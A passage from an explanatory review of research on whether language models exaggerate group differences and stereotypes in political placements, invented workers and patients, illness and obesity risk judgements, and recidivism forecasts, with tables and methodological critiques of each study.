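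The charge is weaker than it seems for the surgery question, because in other sessions both models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, "equally likely" would be the right answer and person X would be mistaken. This could explain a low mark for accuracy, but not why a mistaken estimate should get the lowest possible mark for fairness. The explanation is also unconvincing for the construction workers, because the prompt described them as pouring concrete, which plenty of people in other jobs do.

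Whatever the reason, the form of the question affected the results. If the researchers had offered only the three statements, sex would have appeared to have no effect on either model's answers, but the percentages show that it did. Having a model choose a statement is therefore no substitute for asking it for a forecast.

### From textbook problems to social groups

Current models would probably pass the simplest test, in which they only have to repeat the stated rate for a group. The chess question used by Salinas and colleagues gives some support for this. Prompts that also describe the person, as in the lawyer-engineer problem, would be harder.

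But lawyers and engineers are not sensitive groups, so few people would object to a forecast that treats them differently. The same model might use a rate for engineers but ignore one for an ethnic minority, or it might exaggerate only the rate for the minority. Training gives some reason to expect a difference. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like and less rational answers to the six questions about preferences, but not to the questions about beliefs. They suspect this is partly because developers train models on people's judgments of which answers are good. A forecast about an ethnic group is a question of belief, but people also have strong feelings about which answers are acceptable, and the unanimous "equally likely" answers suggest that the models had learned what people find acceptable.

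None of these studies tested the strongest public models of December 2026 (including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) or the latest open models from China. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and the questions it was given contained no base rates. Jhang's experiments included later models but also supplied no base rates, so how far current models would move towards a stated group rate has not been measured.

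## Do models exaggerate group differences when no base rate is given?

A model asked for someone's risk of losing a job has already learned something about the person's group, and this can influence its answer even when the prompt gives a rate. Studies that gave models no figures reveal these starting beliefs, and in most of them the models exaggerated the differences between groups. Their descriptions of Republicans and Democrats fit the kernel-of-truth hypothesis fairly well, because they exaggerated a real difference in the right direction. But the hypothesis can't explain why models also left Black workers out of most occupations and distinguished between invented groups that did not differ at all.

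### Where models place Republicans and Democrats

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models from 2023 and 2024 where the Republican and Democratic parties stand on ten issues. The questions came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and nine of them used a scale from 1 to 7. Survey respondents had placed both the parties and themselves on the same scales. For each party, the researchers used the average of where its self-described supporters placed themselves as the true figure.

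On a health insurance scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance), Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. Respondents' estimates for the two parties were close, at 5.1 and 2.9. GPT-3.5 estimated 6.9 and 2.3, a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 1.8 between the self-placements.

Jeoung and colleagues then used the Republican positions to calculate g, the strength of the distortion in the simple exaggeration formula of Bordalo and colleagues. A g of zero would mean no exaggeration. For GPT-3.5 on health insurance, g is (6.9 − 4.9) / (4.9 − 3.1), or 1.1. The medians in the table are calculated from Jeoung and colleagues' results for each issue, which cover four of the models.

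| Who placed the parties | Average g | Median g |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The averages overstate how much people exaggerated. One issue, women's role in society, accounts for most of the human average. The two sides' own positions on it differed by only 0.27 points, so respondents who placed Republicans 0.9 points too high had a g above 3. On the typical issue, people barely exaggerated, while most of these models clearly did.

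Some of the models' exaggeration may come from the benchmark. A party's official position can be more extreme than the views of its average supporter. The survey answers also span several decades, while the prompts named no year, so a model describing today's parties would look too extreme if the parties have moved apart over that time. The human respondents also faced the gap between parties and their supporters, but not the mismatch in dates.

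A positive g shows that a model placed Republicans at too extreme a position, but it doesn't explain why. The theory predicts, more specifically, that the distortion should be larger when a group's most distinctive answer is not its most common one. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive answer among Republicans. On defence spending, their most common answer was 4 and their most distinctive was 6. As the theory predicts, all four models in this comparison overstated the Republican position more on defence spending, by up to 2.01 points, compared with at most 0.89 on the liberal-conservative scale. However, the comparison covers only two issues.

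Other results fit the formula less well. It moves both groups outwards by the same amount, but in a separate check GPT-4 placed Democrats about 1.4 to 1.5 points too far towards their end of the scale and Republicans only about 0.5 points too far towards theirs. On a questionnaire about moral values, g was lower than on the political issues for five of the six models, and it was negative for Llama 3 8B.

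### Does a warning help?

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt. The first added an explanation that people overestimate traits that are more common in one group than in another, and linked this to stereotypes. The second asked the model for reasons. The third showed the model its first answer with the same explanation and asked it to revise that answer.

To measure the effect, the researchers took the answer that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats in the model's output. They divided its frequency for Republicans by its frequency for Democrats, then divided the result by the share of real Republicans who chose that answer. A higher score means more exaggeration. GPT-4's average score fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 with the revision. Qwen2.5's score hardly changed, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 11 to 17 with the warning.

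The large drops may be an artefact of counting. The researchers added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. On the scale from liberal to conservative, GPT-4 answered 6 for the Republicans in all 20 runs and never for the Democrats. This gives a ratio of (20 + 1) / (0 + 1), or 21, and dividing that by the 37% of Republicans who chose 6 gives a score of 57. With the warning, the score was 16, which is what five identical answers of 6 would give, since the calculation would be (5 + 1) / (0 + 1) / 0.37.

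Scores for several models and issues drop by the same factor of 3.5. If the researchers ran the changed prompts only five times, GPT-4 could have given the same answer every time and still appeared to improve. Some of the other drops don't follow this pattern and may be real, but the scores aren't enough to show that warning a model about stereotypes makes its estimates more accurate.

### How much does a group explain?

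Another way to measure exaggeration is to check how well group membership predicts people's answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave models the characteristics of real survey respondents, such as age, race, education and political views, and asked how each person would answer. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 10 questions from a US survey and 16 from a survey of 63 countries.

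Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers on whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. On confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' answers and up to 67% in the models' answers. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups.

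These are the most striking cases. The median excess on the US survey was about 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Part of that could be chance, because the models answered for only about 100 respondents per question, while the human figures come from the whole survey. With 100 people in seven political groups, random differences make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation even when it explains nothing, but they can't produce 60%.

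Requiring a single answer can exaggerate group differences even when a model's estimates are accurate. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement. Politics then explains 1% of the variation. If a model with accurate estimates must give one answer per person, it will be right most often by answering "agree" for every conservative and "disagree" for every liberal. Politics then explains all of the variation in its answers. Chen and colleagues also asked for a probability for each possible answer and still found exaggerated differences in most cases, so the single-answer format is probably not the whole explanation.

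The models also misidentified which group was most extreme. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in half of the US comparisons and 72% of those in the international survey. Small samples would cause some of these errors, but exaggeration alone can't explain any of them, because it keeps the groups in the right order.

Neither larger model was a safer choice, and Sonnet usually exaggerated more than Haiku. No model predicted individual answers better than a table of group base rates, which shows how people with the same characteristics usually answer. On the US survey, the table was right 59% of the time, and the best model tied with it. On the international survey, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the models were right 17% to 28% of the time.

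### Invented workers

Occupations have a clearer benchmark than attitudes, because governments count who does each job. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations. The researchers asked for a profile of, say, a nurse in the United States, including gender and ethnicity, and compared the results with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

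All four models exaggerated the gender differences between occupations, though Gemini did so only slightly. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender, and Gemini 89%.

A model asked to describe one electrician may describe the most typical one every time, much as GPT-4.1 answered "heads" to every coin flip. The same model might give an accurate figure if asked what share of electricians are women, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models would estimate that all electricians are men.

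In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, however, the model got the majority gender wrong, which would not happen if it always chose the most typical worker. In 20 of those, it made a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but they made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the four models' output. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, while the real share is 15%. A model that exaggerated the real difference would have put both shares below the true figures. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to increase diversity went too far.

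The results for race are harder to explain. The models underrepresented Black workers by 9 percentage points on average. Black workers were nearly absent from most occupations and appeared mainly in a few, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output. Exaggeration would instead make them too rare in occupations where they are uncommon and too numerous where they are common.

A preference for typical workers could explain part of this, since a group that is rarely the largest in an occupation would rarely appear. But that preference should also have raised the share of White workers, which was instead 31 points too low. Part of that gap arises because the official figures can count a person in more than one category, while the models gave over 99% of their workers a single label. This difference in counting can't explain why the share of Mistral's biologists who were Asian was 87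 points too high.

The results for Hispanic workers fit the theory better. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by about 48 percentage points, and Hispanic workers are in fact overrepresented in that job. The four models therefore exaggerated some group differences, reversed others and nearly erased one group, so a single amplification factor for each model would hide most of its behavior.

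### Group differences that models made up

In the studies described so far, the models could draw on real group differences in their training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility by inventing the groups in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They told models to fill 40 jobs in an imaginary city with applicants from four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs were of four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. After each hire, they told the model whether the person had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

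The researchers scored how strongly each model sorted the groups into different types of job. The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group works in only one type. Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to even out completely. People scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.79 and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Within each family, newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors did.

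The jobs each group got varied from run to run, so the pattern came from the session, not the training text. After a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, a model tended to choose another Tufa for similar jobs.

Repeating an earlier choice does not in itself imply a false belief. When every group is equally likely to succeed at every job, any way of hiring yields 36 successes on average. In a further test, success rates differed, from 75% to 90%, and Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each type of job. The models were right 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. But 40 hires spread over 16 combinations of group and job type leave two or three for each, which is too few to tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one. The models' mistake was to name a best group on so little evidence, though Wu and colleagues had asked them to name one.

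Giving models facts about each person reduced sorting. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the sorting score by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. Offering a bonus for variety reduced sorting the most, bringing most models' scores below the level of random hiring, while asking the models to be fair had a smaller effect.

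The experiment matters for forecasts because a system with memory of past cases could start treating two groups differently after a few chance outcomes. This is another reason for auditors to use a new session for each question, even when the groups are invented.

In another setting, *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) found group differences that had almost no basis. The researchers showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what they saw. They asked other people to predict what members of a group, such as Republicans or city dwellers, would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks. The same two models then guessed, from the words alone, which of two groups each answer belonged to.

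The guesses were right 46% to 60% of the time for people's own interpretations, so the real groups hardly differed. They were right 57% to 79% of the time for people's predictions about groups, and 71% to 99.9% of the time for the models' predictions. The models' predictions did not match the small differences that existed, and further training on real answers did not fix this. The guessing models may have shared the stereotypes they were detecting, which would raise the scores for the models' predictions. Both guessing models are also small and old. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a confident contrast between two groups must have some basis in fact.

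### Associations behind neutral answers

A model can give neutral answers to direct questions and still link groups with stereotypes. In a standard bias test, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of the questions that didn't include the facts needed to answer them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, then gave it and seven other models from 2023 and 2024 an indirect test. The prompt listed words such as "wedding" and "office" and told the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. The score is 1 if every word went to the stereotypical name and 0 if there was no pattern.

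On average, the models followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Because the model has to choose a name for every word, a slight leaning can produce the same score as a strong one. The words "black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to people. Associations of this kind can't exaggerate a true rate, because no statistic exists for how "wonderful" a group is.

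Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. The models tended to follow the stereotype in these decisions too, though less strongly. GPT-4's bias was smaller when the prompt described only one person and asked a yes-or-no question. A forecast about one person is closer to this format, so the results from choosing between two people probably overstate the bias in such forecasts.

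Many newer models reason before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test for 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default, scored 0.41, and o3, which does, scored 0.13, but these are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 and 0.49) or Llama 3.3 70B (0.46 both times).

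Some models probably detect stereotypes while reasoning and avoid them, as they were trained to. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning did not weaken harmless associations in any of the models, such as those from "cause" usually appearing alongside bad things and "restore" alongside good ones. It should have weakened these too if it simply made models rely less on associations from their training text. The drop was also largest for the link between race and guilt, a notorious stereotype, and absent for skin tone, where words like "dark" have other meanings. A model that avoids stereotypes in this way might give a fairer answer about guilt but also discard a real difference in the risk of an illness.

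### From attitudes and occupations to risks

None of these studies had models estimate how likely a person is to fall ill, lose a job or be arrested. The political results are the furthest from such estimates, because a position of 6.9 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to a probability. Models may also be more careful with race or disability than with political parties, since few people object to a blunt description of a party.

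The occupational results are closer to what a forecast needs, but they give the share of women among nurses rather than the share of nurses among women. Converting one into the other can magnify a model's errors. In the job-loss example, members of A make up 60% of those who lose their jobs. If a model estimated 70% instead, the risks would be 14% for A and 6% for B rather than 12% and 8%, so a 10-point error in the group's share would double the gap between the risks.

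That conversion works only if the model's output reflects what it would estimate. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every worker they invented the same gender. If a model asked to invent workers who had lost their jobs similarly made them all members of A, the conversion would give a risk of 20% for A and zero for B. The model would be unlikely to give those figures if asked for the two risks directly.

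## Do forecasts of illness follow stereotypes?

Some studies of illness resemble the one on invented workers. A model invents patients with a named disease, and researchers compare the patients' race and sex with real figures. Only the other studies test forecasts, by having the model read about a person and judge that person's risk.

The patients that language models invent differ greatly from real ones. When models judge risk, though, they mostly rate it higher for the groups in which the illness is actually more common. Few of the researchers who collected these judgments measured how much the ratings differed between groups, and none gave the model a base rate.

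### Who models picture as a patient

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 for short descriptions of patients with a given condition, wording the request ten ways. Women made up 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients it described, compared with about 66% of real patients.

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that reason before they answer. Each model wrote 1,000 descriptions for each of 18 conditions, 36,000 in all. The requests specified patients in the United States. The table compares the results with those published for GPT-4.

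| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which the share of at least one race was off by more than 20 points | 67% | 78% | 89% |
| Conditions in which the share of women was off by more than 20 points | 67% | 56% | 67% |
| Median excess of Black patients, in points | 15 | 44 | 31 |

Both newer models exaggerated the share of patients from whichever sex was the real majority, as the kernel-of-truth hypothesis predicts. The excess of Black patients appeared in conditions with a known link to Black people, such as sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease), lupus and high blood pressure.

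Docking and colleagues also read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning records. The records stated that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without giving any figures, and the model chose a patient from that group. This reasoning resembles the belief that the Irish have red hair. About 38% of American adults with sarcoidosis are Black, so most patients are not, but being Black is the trait that most distinguishes them from other people.

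Heart disease gives a different result. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each invent 15,000 patients across 15 cardiovascular conditions. GPT-4 made 90% of its heart-failure patients male, although about half of real patients are men. It also made 88% of its patients with high blood pressure male, compared with 49% of real patients. Exaggeration of a real sex difference can't explain these figures, because men and women have both conditions in nearly equal numbers.

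GPT-4o did somewhat better. It included too many men in 11 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 19 percentage points, and too many women in the other four. For heart attacks, 93% of its patients were men, compared with 61% in reality.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models made almost every psychiatric patient a woman. Women with depression or generalised anxiety disorder do outnumber men, but only by 1.5 or 2 to 1, so an accurate share of women would be 60% to 67%.

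Models may not match the real figures even when told to. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) instructed GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 to assign race according to US epidemiological data and avoid stereotypes. Each model wrote 100 patients for each of ten diseases. For every disease, every model's racial mix differed significantly from the real one. As with the invented workers, a model that writes one patient per request may keep choosing the typical patient.

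### Why a picture is not a forecast

An invented patient reflects how likely someone with a disease is to belong to a particular group, but a forecast needs the probability that someone in that group has the disease. Multiple sclerosis shows how these probabilities can differ. About 76% of Americans with the disease are women, according to figures cited by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*.

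Suppose the disease affects 3 in 1,000 adults. Among 100,000 women and 100,000 men, 456 women and 144 men would then have it. The risk is 4.6 in 1,000 for a woman and 1.4 in 1,000 for a man. The table compares these figures with the forecasts of two imaginary models.

| | Women among invented patients | Stated risk for a woman | Stated risk for a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real figures | 76% | 4.6 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
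| Model X | 100% | 4.6 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Model Y | 76% | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

An audit of the patients a model invents would fail a model that always describes the most common kind of patient, even if its forecasts were perfect. The same audit would pass a model that invents a realistic mix of patients but gives otherwise similar men and women the same risk estimates.

Of the multiple sclerosis patients GPT-4 generated, 96% were women. If its risk estimates did reflect that share, the error would be proportionally larger for men. The implied risk would be 5.8 in 1,000 for a woman, about a quarter too high, and 0.24 in 1,000 for a man, a sixth of the true figure.

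Researchers can mix up the two probabilities as well. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) measured the probabilities that older open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". It ranked the groups by these probabilities and compared the rankings with official US prevalence for 15 diseases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the median score was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33. Neither further training on medical text nor training on human preferences brought the rankings closer to real prevalence.

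But that sentence is about a group's share of the patients, whereas prevalence is the rate within the group. Indigenous Americans often had the highest rate in the official data, but they are too small a group to make up most of the patients with a common disease. A model that had completely accurate information would rank them low for this sentence and score poorly. The results therefore don't show that the models lacked information about which groups are at higher risk.

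### Symptoms for imaginary people

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) came closer to a forecast by specifying the group and asking for the symptoms. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.7 filled in a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, on behalf of people with a stated race, gender, income and relationship status. Keough instructed the models to give statistically likely answers and named US government data sources in the instructions. Keough then compared the 28,800 responses with a national health survey, except those for transgender people, because the survey doesn't identify them.

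The models overestimated every group's symptom scores, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on average. About 18% of the imaginary people reached the score at which doctors consider treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults. The models also got the gaps between groups wrong in several ways.

| Gap in average score | Real adults | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Black minus White | 0.33 | −0.13 |
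| Hispanic minus White | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| White minus Asian | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Low income minus high income | 2.02 | 4.75 |

The gap between the sexes was about right. The Black-White and Hispanic-White gaps disappeared, and the income gap more than doubled. (The excess in the White-Asian gap could be chance.)

Part of the income result comes from the choice of benchmark. The prompts described the low-income people as on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, and real adults on Medicaid have more symptoms than others who earn as little. When the benchmark is low-income adults on Medicaid, the real gap is 3.29 points, and the models exaggerated it by a factor of about 1.4.

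The models also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 gave Black people lower scores than White people, while DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini gave them higher scores.

### Depression risk in hospital notes

Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of real hospital stays by women with anxiety and removed the words that revealed the patient's sex. They then asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to judge, yes or no, whether each patient was at risk of depression.

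Ahsan and colleagues set the patient's sex or race by changing the model's activations, the layers of numbers it turns text into, instead of stating it in the prompt. They recorded the activations for the sentence "The patient is Female" and inserted them while the model was processing a hospital summary. They did the same for "Male", "Black" and "White".

OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white patients. When the prompt stated the group in words, the gender gap was 3.6 points and the racial gap was 4.3 points, so the size of the racial gap depended heavily on the method.

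Both gaps are in the same direction as real differences in prevalence. In the national survey that Keough used, 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men had depression in 2013–2016, so OLMo's gap between the sexes is not obviously too large. The racial gap is more suspicious because it was larger than OLMo's gap between the sexes, whereas among real adults the Black-White difference in symptoms is only about a third of the difference between the sexes.

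This suggests exaggeration but doesn't prove it, because rates for the whole population may not apply to hospital patients with anxiety, and yes-or-no answers can magnify a small difference.

The same technique can control the demographics of the patients a model invents. Inserting amplified "male" activations made every invented patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis a man and changed little else in the description. Activations taken from the words "prostate cancer" changed the worker's sex in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries. Race was harder to change because the model stores it less compactly. These interventions change the patient's group but don't remove the link between the group and the risk, so they are better suited to detecting a bias than to correcting it.

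### Diabetes and contradictory statistics

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict from hospital notes which patients would later develop type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o's forecasts were weak. Given one patient who developed the disease and one who didn't, it would rate the first as higher risk about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

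The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, only a person's race, ethnicity or sex. It sometimes rated Black, Hispanic and Asian people as being at higher risk than White people, which agrees with US data on diagnosed diabetes. But its explanations contradicted each other. One included the claim, attributed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, that White people had the highest prevalence. Another included the claim that the disease was more common among Black and Hispanic people. The explanations were also inconsistent about whether men or women were at higher risk. In the real data, men are.

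Chaturvedi and colleagues had set the model to give its most probable answer every time, so the contradictions came from differences between the prompts, not from random variation. The researchers did not measure the size of the gaps, but a model that reverses its statistics from one prompt to the next has no stable group base rate to exaggerate. A doctor who saw only one of these answers could not tell that the statistics were unstable.

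Adding patients' demographic details to the hospital notes improved the language models' predictions overall. Those details should have been almost useless on their own, because the study matched patients with and without diabetes by age, sex and race. The researchers suspect the models were relying on unstable shortcuts. In one hospital's data, the details widened the gaps between races and sexes. In a second set of records, from intensive care in Boston, the details narrowed the gap between the sexes but changed the pattern across races.

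### Which child is more likely to become obese?

*Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of audits through their public websites: GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Thinking, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each question described two 10-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and asked which was at higher risk of obesity. Some questions gave both children the same risk factor, such as too little sleep. The researchers asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

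The table shows how many of the six risk-factor questions led each model to choose the child from the minority group.

| Model | Black child over White child | Hispanic child over White child |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini | 6 | 6 |
| GLM | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6 |
| Grok | 4 | 5 |
| Claude | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 1 |

ChatGPT rated the Black child and the White child equal every time. When the children differed in income, the models chose the poorer child in 40 of 42 cases.

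Black and Hispanic children in the United States have higher rates of obesity than White children, and poverty is one of the best-established risk factors. Most answers therefore match the direction of the statistics. But every question stated that all other conditions were equal. Official rates compare groups with different incomes, neighbourhoods and diets, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain if these were the same. Taken literally, the question therefore has no benchmark. A choice between two children also can't show the size of a gap.

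The answers about boys and girls are harder to defend. Worldwide, 9.3% of boys and 6.9% of girls aged 5 to 19 were obese in 2022. Yet when both children had an anxiety disorder, all seven models chose the girl. If the worldwide rates applied to these children, choosing the girl would be correct only if the likelihood ratio of an anxiety disorder were at least 1.4 times as large for girls as for boys. That may be the case, but the answer also fits a stereotype of anxious girls who eat for comfort.

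### Heart risk

Wang and colleagues adapted their method from *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk* (Chan and Kwek, 2025). Chan and Kwek asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which of two patients was at higher risk of cardiovascular disease. In every comparison by race, it chose the Black or South Asian patient over the white one. It usually chose men over women. Population studies support the direction of the racial answers. Men make up 61% of heart-attack patients, which supports the answers about sex, at least for heart attacks. Again, the design could not show the size of any gap.

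Under Bayes' rule, giving both patients a risk factor such as smoking should not change which racial group is rated at higher risk, if the factor is equally strong evidence in both groups. Chan and Kwek nonetheless criticise the model for keeping its answers about race the same. A change of answer needs more justification. When both patients had depression, GPT-4o mini stopped rating the man's risk higher than the woman's and called the two equal. Chan and Kwek cite research that depression raises heart risk more in women, so the change was at least in the right direction.

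The model did worse when it gave numbers without being asked. In 8 of 18 answers about a single patient, it gave a risk of 10% to 20% regardless of the details, and either cited no source or wrongly cited a well-known risk calculator. If a model's figures barely change with the patient's condition, a small difference between groups would be hard to interpret even if the researchers had measured it.

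### Diagnosing patients who have the disease

A ranked list of possible diagnoses is also a kind of forecast. Krieger and colleagues gave GPT-4o the notes of 50 real cardiovascular patients, describing each patient once as a man and once as a woman, and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly in 11 of the 50 cases, and was worse for the woman in eight and for the man in three. The largest difference was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which had an average rank of 9.1 for women and 6.2 for men. In four of the 11 cases, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman.

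Part of this could follow from accurate base rates. Aortic aneurysms are much more common in men, and anxiety disorders are more common in women. A forecaster who accounts for this will rank an aneurysm lower for a woman than for a man with the same symptoms, and so will do worse on women who have one. The test included only people with heart or vascular disease, so it measured the harm of using sex as evidence but none of the benefit. It can't show whether GPT-4o gave sex too much weight.

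Results on race are mixed. Xing and Gouliev varied the patient's race in ten emergency cases. They found several significant differences in how Llama 3.3 and Grok 3 ranked the correct diagnoses, but none for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial bias. Most reported some bias, but one found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models on emergency cases and found no significant differences either.

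### Should race count in a medical forecast?

Some group differences matter for care. Xing and Gouliev note that Black women in the United States are about three times as likely as white women to die from pregnancy-related causes. A model that gave both groups the same risk would understate the danger to Black women, and a clinic that relied on it might monitor them less closely than it should. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in discussing ChatGPT's "equal" answers. Avoiding racial distinctions can withhold information that high-risk groups need, even though it may look fairer.

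Including race in medical calculations has also caused problems. A widely used 2009 formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once their score falls to 20. A patient who was not Black and scored 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same blood test would not, because the adjustment raised the score to 20.9. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a formula without race. Language models can repeat old ideas of this kind. Wang and colleagues cite research in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds.

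The kidney formula differs from a group base rate because it changed the meaning of a patient's own test result, on the assumption that Black people's bodies differ. Dropping the formula does not make any base rate false. But both can mislead when race stands in for something a doctor could ask about or measure. If Black mothers die more often because they receive worse care, the quality of a woman's hospital is better evidence of her risk than her race is, and race should count for less once the hospital is known.

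The obesity audit could not test whether models make this adjustment, because no question varied both race and income. Asking about a Black child from a rich family and a White child from a poor one would show whether race or income affects a model's answer more. Checking whether the model weighs them correctly would require obesity rates broken down by both race and income.

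## Do forecasts of arrest, employment and other social outcomes follow stereotypes?

Some of these forecasts follow stereotypes, but the pattern is less regular than in the studies of illness. In the clearest case, two models gave Black people lower scores for having a high income than Asian people who were equally likely to have one. Three models overestimated the risk of rearrest most for Hispanic defendants and least for Black defendants. In lending, the racial gap changed direction from one prompt to the next. Many of these studies also asked for a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and a model can make different decisions about two people even if it would forecast the same outcome for both. None of the studies tested whether a model follows a stated group base rate.

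### Early models and COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS scores and arrest records of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It reported that the tool had a much higher false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome who are flagged as high risk) for Black defendants than for white ones. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used the same records to test whether language models would repeat the pattern. They gave models of increasing size a short description of each defendant, with a few examples from the dataset, and asked whether the person would reoffend. Half of the tests included the defendant's race.

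| Forecaster | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, race not named | – | – | 1.5 |
| Largest model, race named | 30% | 12.6% | 2.21 |
| COMPAS | 45% | 24% | 1.92 |

(The model's two rates imply a ratio nearer 2.4 than 2.21, but either figure is above the one for COMPAS.)

Naming race raised the ratio, shifting the answers against Black defendants, but did not significantly change accuracy. The largest model was 63% accurate, compared with 66% for COMPAS. The model was worse than COMPAS by the ratio but better by the gap between the two rates, which was 17 percentage points for the model and 21 for COMPAS.

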